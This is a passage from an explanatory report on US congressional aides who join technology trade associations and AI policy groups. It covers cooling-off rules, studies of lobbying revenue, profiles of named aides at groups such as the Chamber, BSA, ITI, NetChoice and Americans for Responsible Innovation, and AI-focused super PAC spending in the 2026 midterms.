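# Congressional staff who move to technology trade associations and AI policy groups

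## Why do policy groups hire congressional aides, and what may those aides do?

Members of the US Congress rely on paid aides to research, draft and negotiate legislation. Few aides stay for a whole career. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, a study of congressional payrolls from 2001 to 2016, found that more than 15% of full-time aides left each year. Some go through the "revolving door" to jobs with organisations that try to influence the laws they used to work on. In technology policy, these employers include companies, lobbying firms, trade associations, advocacy groups and think tanks. Many now have a position on how Congress should regulate AI and whether federal law should override state AI laws.

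### The work and the employers

A legislative assistant in a member's office follows several subjects and may be the only person there who has read a given AI bill closely. The assistant meets with groups interested in the bill, advises the member how to vote and prepares amendments. Committee counsel are lawyers who prepare hearings, negotiate wording with the other party's staff and draft the text the committee will vote on. A chief of staff runs the office and decides which issues are worth the member's time.

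Outside groups deal mostly with aides. *Exit Strategy* (Shepherd and You, 2019) counted the phone calls and meetings that lobbyists for foreign governments reported between 2007 and 2010. Lobbyists for domestic clients do not have to report contacts in such detail. Staff handled 68% of the contacts with House offices and 81% of those with Senate offices.

The groups that hire former aides differ in who funds them and in how much lobbying tax law allows. Companies fund trade associations through dues. These associations may lobby for their members' common interests without a cap, but members cannot deduct the share of dues spent on lobbying. Foundations or individual donors usually fund advocacy groups. An advocacy group that organises as a "social welfare" group may also lobby without a cap, but its donors get no tax deduction. Most think tanks are charities, so their donors can deduct gifts,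 but lobbying may not form a substantial part of their work. A charity can instead choose a fixed spending limit: 20% of the first $500,000 of its budget and a falling share of the rest, up to $1 million a year.

Much work on legislation does not count toward that limit. The tax rules do not treat research as lobbying if it lays out the facts fully enough for readers to form their own view, even if it reaches a conclusion about a bill. They also exclude technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. A former aide at a think tank can therefore work on AI legislation for most of the week and use very little of the allowance.

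Much of what these employers want from Congress on AI concerns preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law on the same subject. If a state requires AI developers to publish safety plans and Congress then forbids states to impose such requirements, the state's rule no longer applies, even if Congress puts nothing in its place. A moratorium would have that effect for a set number of years. Under floor preemption, Congress would set a minimum standard for safety plans, and the state could still demand more. The difference between these outcomes can depend on a few words in a bill, which is one good reason to hire someone who has drafted legislation.

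### The House rule

Since 1989, Congress has restricted what its former staff may do. It tightened enforcement in 2007 with the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act, after the Jack Abramoff lobbying scandal. *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024), from the House Committee on Ethics, explains how the restrictions apply to departing aides.

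The rule covers an aide to a member, a committee or the leadership who earned at least 75% of a member's salary. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500 a year, or $10,875 a month. Congress again blocked its own pay rise, so the threshold is the same for 2026, as the House Committee on Ethics confirmed in *The 2026 Outside Earned Income Limit and Salaries Triggering the Financial Disclosure* (2026).

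The aide must have earned at that rate for at least 60 days of her last 12 months on the payroll. The House pays by the month, so any two months at that rate are enough. A bonus can raise an aide's pay to that rate if the office pays it as a temporary salary increase, not as a lump sum.

A covered aide faces a one-year cooling-off period after her last day on the payroll, during which she may not contact her former office on behalf of anyone else to influence official action. For an aide to a single member, "former office" means that member and the member's staff. For a committee aide, it means every current member and employee of the committee, plus anyone who sat on it during her final year. The committee aide's ban covers any official subject, even those outside the committee's jurisdiction. For a leadership aide, the ban covers contact with the current leaders and their staff.

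The ban covers much more than lobbying in the everyday sense. A former aide breaks it if she phones her old office to set up a meeting for a client, even if she doesn't attend, or if she asks the office to help a friend's nonprofit, even unpaid. Sitting silently in a meeting may also break it. University employees are exempt when they speak for the university, but think tank employees are not. In one of the committee's examples, a former aide may not schedule a meeting for her new think tank with the two members who used to employ her. Each violation is a felony, punishable by up to a year in prison, or up to five years if it was wilful. In 2012 a court sentenced a former Senate aide to a year's probation for breaking the ban.

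Still, a covered aide may lobby the rest of the House, the whole Senate, federal agencies and state governments as soon as she leaves, so long as she does not represent a foreign government or political party. She may also advise her new colleagues on how to lobby her old boss, provided her involvement is not disclosed. The committee reasons that such advice carries no risk of improper influence because the officials being lobbied do not know she is involved. This reasoning addresses personal favours but not inside knowledge, since an adviser who knows what a member will accept is useful even if the member does not know the advice came from her.

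Before they leave, covered aides must also notify the Ethics Committee within three business days of starting to negotiate with a private employer, and must step back from official work that creates a conflict. Sending a résumé or having an exploratory chat does not count as negotiating. The notices are confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether an aide working on an AI bill was discussing a job with a group that had a stake in it. The 2007 law requires both chambers to post public notices about departing staff who face lobbying restrictions, but these contain less information. The U.S. Senate's *Post Employment Lobbying Restrictions (2023)*, for example, lists each person's name, old office and restriction dates, but not their new employer.

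### Two aides, one trade association

In a hypothetical example, two technology aides leave the same House member's office on 30 June 2026 and join the same trade association. One earned $95,000 a year and the other $140,000, and neither received a bonus.

| Until 30 June 2027 | Aide on $95,000 | Aide on $140,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Former boss and that office | May lobby at once | May not contact them for the association to influence official action |
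| Rest of the House, and the Senate | May lobby at once | May lobby at once |
| Federal agencies and state officials | May lobby at once | May lobby at once |
| Unseen advice on how to lobby the former boss | Allowed | Allowed, if her name stays out of it |
| Notice of job negotiations before leaving | Not required | Required and confidential |

Most aides, like the one earning $95,000, are paid less than the threshold. By Wirsching's count, it covered only 10% to 13% of congressional staff in the years after the 2007 law, though it covered about a third of committee staff. Average pay over the whole period she studied was $63,576.

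The Senate is stricter with both higher-paid and lower-paid aides. According to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *U.S. Senate Code of Official Conduct Training* (2026), former aides who earned $130,500 or more may not lobby anyone in the Senate for a year. Lower-paid aides who become lobbyists or join an employer that has lobbyists may not lobby their former office for a year. The committee's older *Post-Employment Restrictions Quick Reference* (2020) adds a limit for personal-office aides who had substantive committee duties.

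If the two aides in the example had worked for a senator, and the association had lobbyists, the aide earning $95,000 could not lobby her old boss, and the one earning $140,000 could not lobby any senator. Both could still advise behind the scenes. The Senate is laxer than the House about job talks, which it counts as a negotiation only once an employer has made an offer.

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a person whose lobbying takes up less than 20% of their working time for a client does not have to register as a lobbyist. *Empirical Research on the Revolving Door ‘Shadow Lobbyists’* examined former members and aides who worked at lobbying firms without registering. It found that a firm's revenue rose by 8% to 10% when a former member or aide joined, whether or not that person was registered. This suggests that the public register misses people whom clients value about as highly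 as those on it. Unregistered former aides are still bound by the cooling-off rule, under which a single phone call can be a crime even if it does not count as lobbying under the 1995 act.

### What employers seem to pay for

A former aide knows a subject, how bills move, and people who still work in Congress. It is hard to tell whether an employer hires her for her knowledge or her connections, because she brings both. Lobbyists tend to say it is the knowledge. *The Power of K Street* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen) cites a 1989 survey in which lobbyists rated knowledge of policy and process above personal connections.

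*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), by Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, separates the value of a lobbyist's connections from the value of her expertise. It tracks the revenue of lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When that senator leaves office, the lobbyist loses the connection but still knows as much about policy as before. Revenue fell by 24% immediately and did not recover. The fall was larger for lobbyists tied to more powerful politicians. The economists' earlier summary, based on their working paper, put the loss at about $177,000 a year for a typical lobbyist's practice, lasting at least three years.

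Former aides' lobbying revenue did not fall before their senator left office, as it might have if the senator's declining influence had already been driving clients away. The drop also appears in a small set of unexpected exits, according to the working paper passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010). This is the strongest evidence that clients pay for access, but about three quarters of the revenue remained after the senator left. The lobbyist's expertise or other contacts may account for much of that remainder.

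Wirsching examined the question using the pay threshold that triggers the cooling-off period. If access is valuable, aides who plan to lobby should want to avoid that period by earning slightly less than the threshold. One of her interviewees recalled a colleague who turned down a pay rise for this reason. In payroll data covering 59,471 full-time aides, salaries were distributed smoothly around the 75% threshold before the 2007 law. Afterward, there were about 18% more observations just below it than just above. The bunching was sharpest among Senate and committee staff, whose contacts are the most valuable.

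She then looked at aides whose pay dropped from above the pay threshold to below it. They were two to three percentage points more likely to become lobbyists by the end of the following year, when the average rate was 1.5%. In their first year they brought in an estimated $215,038 in lobbying revenue, compared with $98,481 for covered aides. The gap had mostly closed by the second year after they left Congress, when the covered aides could contact their old offices again. It is hard to explain that timing by expertise, because aides still have their expertise after 12 months.

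Wirsching acknowledges that these are only associations. Aides who arrange a pay cut may differ from their colleagues in ambition or in how early they lined up a job. The fall in the premium was statistically significant in only some of her estimates. Few aides take such a cut, with 796 dropping below the pay threshold in the nine years after the law.

*Working for the Revolving Door* (Bils and Judd, 2025) formalizes the idea that access fades. It models a lobbyist's value as h = q × v(τ), where q is the amount of her connections still in government and v(τ) grows with τ, her years of service. Because the two are multiplied, a lobbyist with no contacts left has no value, however experienced she is. The model assumes this rather than demonstrating it, and the 2012 revenue data suggest that the assumption is too strong. Still, the model has an awkward implication for reformers who want to pay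 aides more. Better pay keeps people in Congress longer, so those who eventually leave have more experience to sell and more friends still inside.

The case that employers hire aides for their expertise rests largely on a study by Shepherd and You of future lobbyists who were still working in Congress. They matched payroll records for 2001 to 2014 with lobbying reports and found 4,520 aides who later became lobbyists. House members who employed more of these aides sponsored more bills and scored higher on an index of how far a member's bills advance towards becoming law. The extra bills tended to concern health, the environment and domestic commerce. Shepherd and You argue that aides work harder to show their skills to potential lobbying employers, which would mean that those employers value skill. The link between departing aides and productivity disappeared when a member left suddenly,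 through death, defeat or scandal, and aides could not time their own exit.

The size of this effect is doubtful. Shepherd and You say that a typical increase in future lobbyists on staff, about a third of a person, is associated with a 20% higher score for the average member. But their regression uses the logarithm of the score, so the coefficient they report (0.0317) implies an increase of roughly 1%. They found no productivity effect in the Senate. These results were carefully tested, but they are also associations, and able aides may simply be better at both legislative work and lobbying.

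By contrast, they found that House offices with an aide who would later join a lobbying firm also had more contact with lobbying firms, mostly through staff. An aide can build expertise and a network in the same meeting.

Clients of lobbying firms seem to pay for access, and the senator-exit result is difficult to explain in any other way. It is much less clear how far this applies to employers in AI policy. The revenue studies leave out in-house lobbyists, including those at trade associations and advocacy groups, because disclosure reports do not show how much each one earns for the employer. The data also omit think tank staff who never register as lobbyists. A think tank that wants a readable paper on preemption may hire an aide simply for expertise.

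LegiStorm, a company that sells data on congressional staff, counted a record 866 moves from Congress to lobbying in 2025, 60% more than in 2024. The previous high was 777 in 2007, when many aides left ahead of the new law. Some increase was expected in 2025 because departures usually pick up in the year after a presidential election. The count includes former members of Congress as well as aides, and it covers all subjects, with no separate figure for technology or AI. LegiStorm does not explain how it decides what counts as a move to lobbying, and its count may well omit aides who joined think tanks and never registered as lobbyists.

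## Which aides joined the technology trade associations?

Of eight former congressional aides who joined the US Chamber of Commerce, BSA, ITI or NetChoice, only Michael Richards had a record of working on AI in Congress. Two had worked on telecommunications and other technology issues. The other five were legislative generalists or had expertise in subjects such as tax and defence. At least four of the eight changed jobs before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

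| Aide | Job in Congress | Job at the association | Joined | Subjects in Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Richards | Legislative director to Reps. Pete Olson and Scott Franklin | Chamber: executive director of policy for technology (has left) | Probably 2021 or 2022 | AI, communications |
| Danielle Brown | General counsel, House Ways and Means Committee | BSA: senior director, legislative strategy | October 2022 | General |
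| Bruce Miller | Chief of staff to Rep. Mark Amodei | BSA: senior director, legislative strategy | October 2022 | General |
| Margaret McCarthy | Legislative director to Rep. Doris Matsui | ITI: senior director, government affairs | Between 2019 and early 2025 | Telecommunications |
| Jonathan Pawlow | Legislative director to Rep. Adam Smith | ITI: senior director, government affairs | Between 2019 and early 2025 | General |
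| Zach Lilly | Legislative assistant to Rep. Dave Reichert | NetChoice: director of government affairs | July 2021 | Technology, telecommunications |
| Amy Bos | Legislative director to Rep. Jim Sensenbrenner | NetChoice: vice president of government affairs | January 2022 | General, including judiciary policy |
| Tyler Fields | Staff of the House Ways and Means Committee | NetChoice: government affairs associate | Not public | Social Security, tax, welfare |

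### The Chamber of Commerce

The US Chamber of Commerce represents companies in every sector, so many of its members use AI without developing it. Its Technology Engagement Center (C_TEC) handles technology policy. Almost 60% of small businesses say they use AI in their operations, according to the Chamber's *Chamber Technology Engagement Center*.

The Chamber wants one set of national rules. In *U.S. Chamber Lauds Unified National Framework Governing AI* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026), its policy chief, Neil Bradley, welcomed a White House proposal for such rules as a way "to prevent a 50-state patchwork". The Chamber also wants the rules to be narrow. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, urged the New York City Council to regulate only clearly defined high-risk uses. He warned that broad definitions could cover customer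 service software and other routine business tools. He also suggested that the city might not need its own bills because New York State had just passed an AI law, the RAISE Act, although the Chamber was asking Congress to override state laws.

Richards had worked for Representative Pete Olson of Texas, who co-chaired the House AI Caucus, a group of members interested in AI policy. He was Olson's lead staffer for the caucus and handled communications and technology issues for him on the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Michael Richards*. When Olson retired, Richards took the same job with Representative Scott Franklin of Florida before joining C_TEC. The Chamber's biography gives Franklin's district as Florida's 15th, which he represented only from January 2021 to January 2023, so Richards probably moved to C_TEC in those two years.

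At C_TEC he managed the Chamber's work on AI and directed a working group of more than 100 companies and trade associations, which drew up AI principles. He rose to executive director of policy. In an article praising the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Richards (2025) argued for an "AI learning period," which in practice would mean a moratorium on state AI laws, to give Congress time to write a federal framework and avoid a patchwork of state laws.

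Richards also registered to lobby for the Chamber in Virginia on 8 December 2025, on subjects including AI, privacy and data centres, according to VPAP's *Michael Richards* (2025). VPAP is a nonprofit that tracks money and lobbying in the state. The Chamber now calls him its former executive director, so he must have left after registering.

Of the eight aides, only Richards could plausibly have been hired for his knowledge of AI policy. Olson had already retired, so Richards did not bring the Chamber a connection to a sitting co-chair of the AI Caucus. But he did know Franklin's office, and any lobbying group can use a legislative director's skills.

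### BSA

BSA, also called the Software Alliance, represents companies that make software for other businesses. It promotes risk management for AI. Brown's page on its website links to a BSA panel on why AI legislation should include tools like the risk management framework from NIST, the federal standards agency. The framework gives companies a method for finding and reducing the risks of their own AI systems.

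BSA (2022) announced on 24 October 2022 that it had hired Brown and Miller to help lead its legislative team and its dealings with Congress. Brown had spent 20 years on the staff of the House Judiciary Committee and the tax-writing Ways and Means Committee. Miller had worked in Congress for more than 18 years, including a period with the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members. He joined BSA from Kyndryl, an IT services company, where he was director of federal affairs.

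Five weeks before ChatGPT came out, Craig Albright, who ran BSA's US government relations, said the two hires' "decades of experience on Capitol Hill" would be invaluable. He listed four issues of growing importance: privacy, cybersecurity, AI and international data transfers. So BSA was already interested in AI law, but the two people it hired knew Congress better than they knew AI. BSA still lists Brown on its staff, and its profile of her lists experience in seven fields, including tax, antitrust and immigration but not AI.

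Albright had made a similar move years earlier. The Hill's *Software Alliance bulks up* reported that he joined BSA after working at the World Bank, in the White House and in Congress.

### ITI

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) has 80 member companies, including chipmakers, cloud providers and leading AI developers. This range of members shapes its view of regulation. Flynn (2026), in *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn*, told the Senate Banking Committee that a rule aimed at one part of the industry affects the rest. For instance, a rule on AI models would change how cloud companies allocate computing power and plan data centres, which would affect the chip market.

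Flynn, a senior vice president at ITI, wanted Congress to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body that assesses advanced models, in law and give it more money. In October 2025, ITI asked the White House to work with Congress on a single risk-based standard that would preempt state rules (Smith, 2025, *ITI Calls for Unified Federal Framework to Streamline AI Regulation*). ITI complained that states had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

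Pawlow had spent 12 years in Congress and came to ITI directly from the office of Adam Smith, a Washington Democrat. ITI wanted him to work on the annual defence bill, supply chains and government purchasing, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. ITI's announcements give no sign that it hired him or McCarthy to work on AI.

McCarthy's field was telecommunications. MeriTalk's *Margaret McCarthy Joins ITI* reports that, besides working for Matsui, she had been a senior staffer on the House Communications Subcommittee and an assistant to two senators. She then ran Mobile Future, a telecom industry group whose members included AT&T and Verizon. Next TV's *Margaret McCarthy Joins Tech Group ITI* reports that she also advised a member of the Federal Communications Commission. The exact years of the two ITI appointments are uncertain, but Jason Oxman, who became ITI's president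 in 2019, welcomed both recruits.

In the U.S. Senate's *Lobbying Report* (2025), ITI listed both as lobbying on artificial intelligence in the first three months of that year, including on a bill about AI research. But it listed all seven of its in-house lobbyists under that issue, and it also listed Pawlow under tax, broadband, defence and commercial space. A listing under artificial intelligence is therefore weak evidence that a lobbyist specialises in it.

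Some of ITI's recruitment has been unrelated to AI. It hired Jennifer McCloskey from Senator Robert Casey's office to work on tax policy and Senate outreach, according to Next TV's *ITI Names Government Affairs Director*.

### NetChoice and CCIA

In its entry in Wisconsin's lobbying register, NetChoice describes itself as a trade association of e-commerce businesses. It fights regulation in court as well as in legislatures. When it hired the litigator Corbin Barthold, NetChoice said he would work to ensure that the First Amendment "fully protects" AI. If judges agreed, they could strike down many state rules on what AI systems may produce, and Congress would not have to preempt those rules.

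Bos worked in Congress for 16 years, most notably for Sensenbrenner, whom she also advised on Judiciary Committee matters. She then worked for the Internet Association, another trade group, before moving to NetChoice. Lilly went from Reichert's office to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, and then to NetChoice, which says he has extensive experience in technology and telecommunications policy. NetChoice has since promoted both of them, and ProPublica lists both as its federal lobbyists. Bos also lobbies in Virginia, where she registered in May 2025 and listed AI among her subjects, according to VPAP's *NetChoice*.

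NetChoice hired Bos and Lilly after the members they had worked for left Congress, Reichert in January 2019 and Sensenbrenner in January 2021. The lobbyists in the 2012 revenue study lost about a quarter of their income when the senator they had worked for left office. NetChoice presumably valued what Bos and Lilly knew, or the other people they had met in Congress.

Fields holds a more junior post. On the Ways and Means Committee he supported the subcommittees on Social Security, tax, and work and welfare. He now researches technology legislation and helps shape strategy on AI, antitrust, content moderation and privacy, according to NetChoice's page *Tyler Fields*. Because these subjects are new for him, his knowledge of how Congress works was probably more useful to NetChoice than his policy background. For Bartlett Cleland, the association's general counsel, earlier work in Congress was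 closer to NetChoice's issues. *About Bartlett Cleland*, also from NetChoice, describes his part in early congressional debates about the internet, including encryption.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) has campaigned since 1972 for policies that it says encourage competition in technology. In 2026 it published a study by the consultancy RBB Economics that found generative AI prices were falling fast and competitors kept overtaking the market leaders. An association can use such findings to argue that AI does not need special competition rules.

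Michael Marn, a former congressional aide, joined CCIA, and his move is discussed further with the fight over state AI laws. Three people CCIA hired in 2026 did not come directly from Congress. Matt Mandel became its head of federal affairs in July after lobbying for two wireless industry groups (CCIA 2026). In August CCIA hired Rachel Grey from the National Small Business Association and Theo Leavell from the Commerce Department's trade agency, but assigned neither to AI. In May it had promoted Brian McMillan to its top US policy post. He had worked on technology and AI for almost a decade before joining CCIA, which did not say where.

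### The growth of AI lobbying

Lobbying disclosures show that AI became a major subject in Washington around 2023. Tanglis and O'Grady (2026), in *Generative Influence*, searched House filings for mentions of AI, data centres or autonomous vehicles. They work for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that opposes blanket preemption of state AI laws. They found 1,311 lobbyists in 2020 and 1,332 in 2022. The count jumped to 2,210 in 2023 and reached 3,570 in 2025, or 26% of all federal lobbyists.

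Lilly, Bos, Brown and Miller all changed jobs before that jump, so they cannot have moved in response to it. Richards probably moved before it too. The associations already employed these aides when AI legislation became important, and some of the aides then took it up alongside their other work.

Many other lobbyists seem to have done the same. Between 2022 and 2025, the number who reported work on AI rose by 2,238, but the total number of federal lobbyists rose by only 1,036. Turnover could account for some of the difference, since new AI lobbyists may have replaced people who left the profession. Still, a large share of the increase probably came from established lobbyists who added AI to the subjects they covered.

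The same research also counted 6,110 pairings of a lobbyist with a client. Someone who lobbied on AI for five companies in 2025 counts once in the 3,570 and five times in the 6,110. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), an article for the news site Sludge, describes both figures as counts of lobbyists, which can make it seem that there are far more AI lobbyists than there are. Tanglis and O'Grady prefer the larger number as a measure of activity because it rises when more clients hire the same person. Dividing pairings by lobbyists gives about 1.7 AI clients per lobbyist in 2025, compared with 1.3 in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the pairings in 2025.

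The Chamber had 91 AI lobbyists in 2025, more than any other organisation. Microsoft came next with 63, and ITI had 45. BSA, NetChoice and CCIA are not among the 31 largest employers of AI lobbyists, each of which had at least 28. These totals include anyone who reported lobbying on AI for the organisation even once during the year, and all of them may have worked on other issues too. ITI's own report for early 2025 named only seven people, so most of its 45 must come from other filings, such as those of outside lobbying firms. Most of the Chamber's 91 may have had no more background in AI than Pawlow or Brown.

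## Which aides joined AI think tanks and advocacy groups?

Former congressional aides work for groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate. Most of those whose job histories are public held other jobs between Congress and their current post, so any cooling-off period had probably ended before they joined. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which advocates for AI safeguards, is the best-documented employer and lists its employees' earlier jobs. A former aide to Senator Chuck Schumer co-leads Leading the Future, a network that favors lighter regulation and spends money on elections.

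| Aide | Job in Congress | Other jobs since Congress | Job at the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doug Calidas | Chief of staff to Sen. Amy Klobuchar | Harvard fellow | ARI: senior vice president of government affairs |
| Satya Thallam | Chief economist, Senate homeland security committee | White House budget office, law firm | ARI: senior vice president of government affairs (no longer listed) |
| Mitch Kominsky | Counsel, Senate Republican Policy Committee and House Oversight Committee | Transportation Department, investment firm | ARI: vice president of government affairs |
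| Sarah Kessel | Professional staff, Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee | None clearly dated | ARI: director of government affairs |
| Chris MacKenzie | Communications director to Reps. Terri Sewell and Kendra Horn | Chamber of Progress | ARI: vice president of communications |
| Josh Vlasto | Aide to Sen. Chuck Schumer | New York governor's office, crypto super PAC | Leading the Future: co-leader |

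### ARI's origins and funding

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Eric Gastfriend, who had run a digital health company, founded ARI in late 2023. They launched it publicly the following March, saying in *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) that it would work on harms AI already causes, such as algorithmic bias; national security, including export controls; and risks that might emerge as AI becomes more capable. ARI is a social welfare group, so it can lobby without a cap.

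The founders said at the launch that individuals, not industry, would fund ARI. It still refuses money from companies and from outside the United States, but its donors now include organisations such as the Omidyar Network and Coefficient Giving, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy, whose *Americans for Responsible Innovation General Support* lists a recommended grant of $3 million over two years under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. So ARI does not depend on AI companies, but one of its funders already believes that advanced AI may be dangerous.

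Carson also co-founded a separate nonprofit, Public First Action, with former Republican congressman Chris Stewart. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic has given the group millions of dollars on condition that none of the money goes to elections. ARI's ban on corporate money therefore does not apply to its president's other group.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) sometimes works with the trade associations. ARI and ITI led a letter from more than 60 companies, nonprofits and universities asking Congress to establish the US AI Safety Institute in law, according to ARI's *Tech Industry and Safety Groups Push for AI Safety Institute*. In 2026, ITI made the same request for the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The two groups disagree about state laws, which ITI wants Congress to preempt.

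### The aides at ARI

Calidas held four posts in Klobuchar's office, ending as chief of staff, and had also been chief counsel to Senator Joe Manchin. None of his Senate jobs had technology in the title. At Harvard, where he has been a fellow since 2022, he studies how politics affects federal support for scientific research and high-tech manufacturing. He leads both ARI's policy development and its outreach to policymakers, according to the Federation of American Scientists. His job at ARI therefore draws on both his policy knowledge and his experience of Congress.

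ARI's lobbying report for July to September 2024 named Calidas and Thallam as its only in-house lobbyists and put its spending at $230,000. It said they lobbied the House and the Senate but didn't specify which offices (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2024). Both of Calidas's former bosses were still senators at the time, whereas the former bosses of NetChoice's two lobbyists had already left Congress. ProPublica's *Lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation* shows that ARI also used an outside lobbyist, Patrick Hayes, who had been Manchin's chief of staff. If ARI valued Calidas and Hayes partly for their access to Manchin, that access became less useful when he left the Senate in January 2025.

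Thallam spent nearly five years handling regulatory reform at the Senate homeland security committee and then reviewed agencies' rules at the White House Office of Management and Budget, according to the Federalist Society's *Satya Thallam*. He was a political appointee there in the first Trump administration. He joined ARI from the law firm Arnold & Porter in May 2024 (Gastfriend, 2024, *Former OMB Senior Official Joins New AI Policy Advocacy Organization*). A lobbyist who had served under Trump complemented one who had run a Democratic senator's office, especially at a group that calls itself bipartisan.

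Kominsky has the clearest technology record of the ARI lobbyists. He worked on emerging technology as counsel in both chambers, then led technology policy at the federal road safety agency and founded Futureland Ventures, an investment firm. Axios' *Tech policy job news* (2025) reported his move to ARI that April. *Tech & Public Policy Center Names Global and National AI Governance Leaders* (2026), from Georgetown's McCourt School, says his ARI work now includes chatbots, AI agents, export controls and energy. Kessel came from a committee that deals with energy, which has become an AI issue because data centres use so much electricity. She has also consulted for Senate campaigns.

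Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Team* listed 36 people in late November 2026, not counting its outside advisers. Their previous jobs break down as follows:

| Background | People |
|---|---|
| Former congressional aides | 6 |
| Former member of Congress (Carson) | 1 |
| No congressional job listed | 29 |

ARI employs at least six former congressional aides, and possibly more, since its staff biographies are only a line or two long and may leave jobs out. The two not yet mentioned are Blair Mallin, ARI's chief of staff, who once ran operations for Klobuchar, and Aaron Dorshow, a policy analyst who was a policy assistant on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Three of the six work on the five-person government affairs team. Dorshow is the only one who works as a policy researcher. His policy colleagues came mostly from universities, the armed forces, federal agencies,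 consulting and other nonprofits. ARI seems to hire former aides mainly to deal with Congress and to look elsewhere for AI expertise.

Other lobbying teams on the safety side draw heavily on Congress. In July 2026, Jeffrey H. Starr signed a report in the U.S. Senate's database for a group with an address in Delaware. The report covers lobbying on "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". Its seven lobbyists were five former congressional aides and two former members of Congress, who between them had served both parties. One of the former members was Stewart, Carson's co-founder at Public First Action. Two of the aides, Clay White and Liam Anderson, had worked for Stewart in the House.

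In September 2026 ARI began to expand beyond Washington. It plans to add a dozen staff to work on AI policy in all 50 states, including the risks of the most advanced models and threats to workers and children. In Rocco's announcement, *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*, Carson said that the states could "no longer be treated as a secondary front". Route Fifty's *AI safety advocacy group launches new state-level effort* notes that Congress was then considering a bill to preempt some state rules on catastrophic risk. ITI had hired a vice president in spring 2025 to help launch its own state programme. A former congressional aide's contacts are less useful in a state legislature than in Congress.

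### From Congress to industry to ARI

MacKenzie was a communications aide to Representative John Delaney when Delaney founded the House AI Caucus. He then ran communications for Sewell and for Horn, who sat on the House science committee. After Horn lost her seat, he joined the Chamber of Progress, which calls itself a centre-left technology industry coalition. Its corporate partners have no vote on its positions, according to the National Law Review's *Chamber of Progress*. MacKenzie then moved to ARI.

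MacKenzie worked for an industry coalition before joining ARI, which refuses industry money, so his career doesn't easily fit the pattern of aides who leave Congress for industry and stay on its side. Both groups wanted someone who could run a press operation. Two of his three former bosses had left Congress before he joined ARI, so it probably hired him more for his skill than his access. His past employers are also a poor guide to what he argues for now. He wrote *Voters Warn Trahan*, ARI's announcement of a petition against preemption.

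Michael Richards had also worked for a leader of the AI Caucus before he argued for a pause in state AI laws at the US Chamber of Commerce. Employers with opposing aims found experience with the caucus useful.

Kirsten D'Souza also came to ARI from the Chamber of Progress, in the same group of hires as Kominsky. She became coalitions director, a job that involves recruiting other organisations to support a campaign. Axios does not mention her having worked in Congress. ARI no longer lists her, and someone else now has the post.

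### Leading the Future and Build American AI

Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to support politicians who favour light regulation and one national set of AI rules. Its leaders argue that differing state laws would slow the spread of AI, deny American workers its benefits and help China take the lead, according to *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

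Vlasto runs the network with Zac Moffatt. He worked for Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and for Andrew Cuomo when Cuomo was governor of New York. He is also a spokesman for Fairshake, a super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates sceptical of cryptocurrency and helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown. Leading the Future wants to repeat that success, so Vlasto's work for Fairshake was probably a stronger qualification than his time with Schumer. Still, a former Schumer aide may help persuade Democrats to take the network seriously. Moffatt, who was digital director of Mitt Romney's campaign and co-founded the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory, may do the same with Republicans.

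That firm supplied more of the network's leadership than any congressional office. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* found that it had employed both Nathan Leamer, who runs the affiliated nonprofit Build American AI, and Jill Barclay, the nonprofit's president on paper. Build American AI runs issue ads and promotes federal over state regulation. It planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the spring of 2026 and does not have to name its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. It also sent candidates a questionnaire about AI policy. By August, as voters turned against data centres, it was campaigning in battleground states in support of the centres, according to Curi (2026), *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*.

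Public First, the rival network, has a similar structure, with super PACs for each party and a nonprofit. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

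According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), Democrats won control of Congress in November, and the groups that wanted faster AI development struggled to turn their money into victories. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million.

These sums are much larger than what ARI pays for lobbying. Legis1, a company that sells data on Congress, puts ARI's lobbying spending at $2.81 million from April 2024 to early 2026, about a third of what Leading the Future spent against Bores in one primary. Election spending also depends much less on former aides, because a super PAC can pressure a member of Congress through television advertisements without contacting the member's office.

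### Think tanks and fellowships

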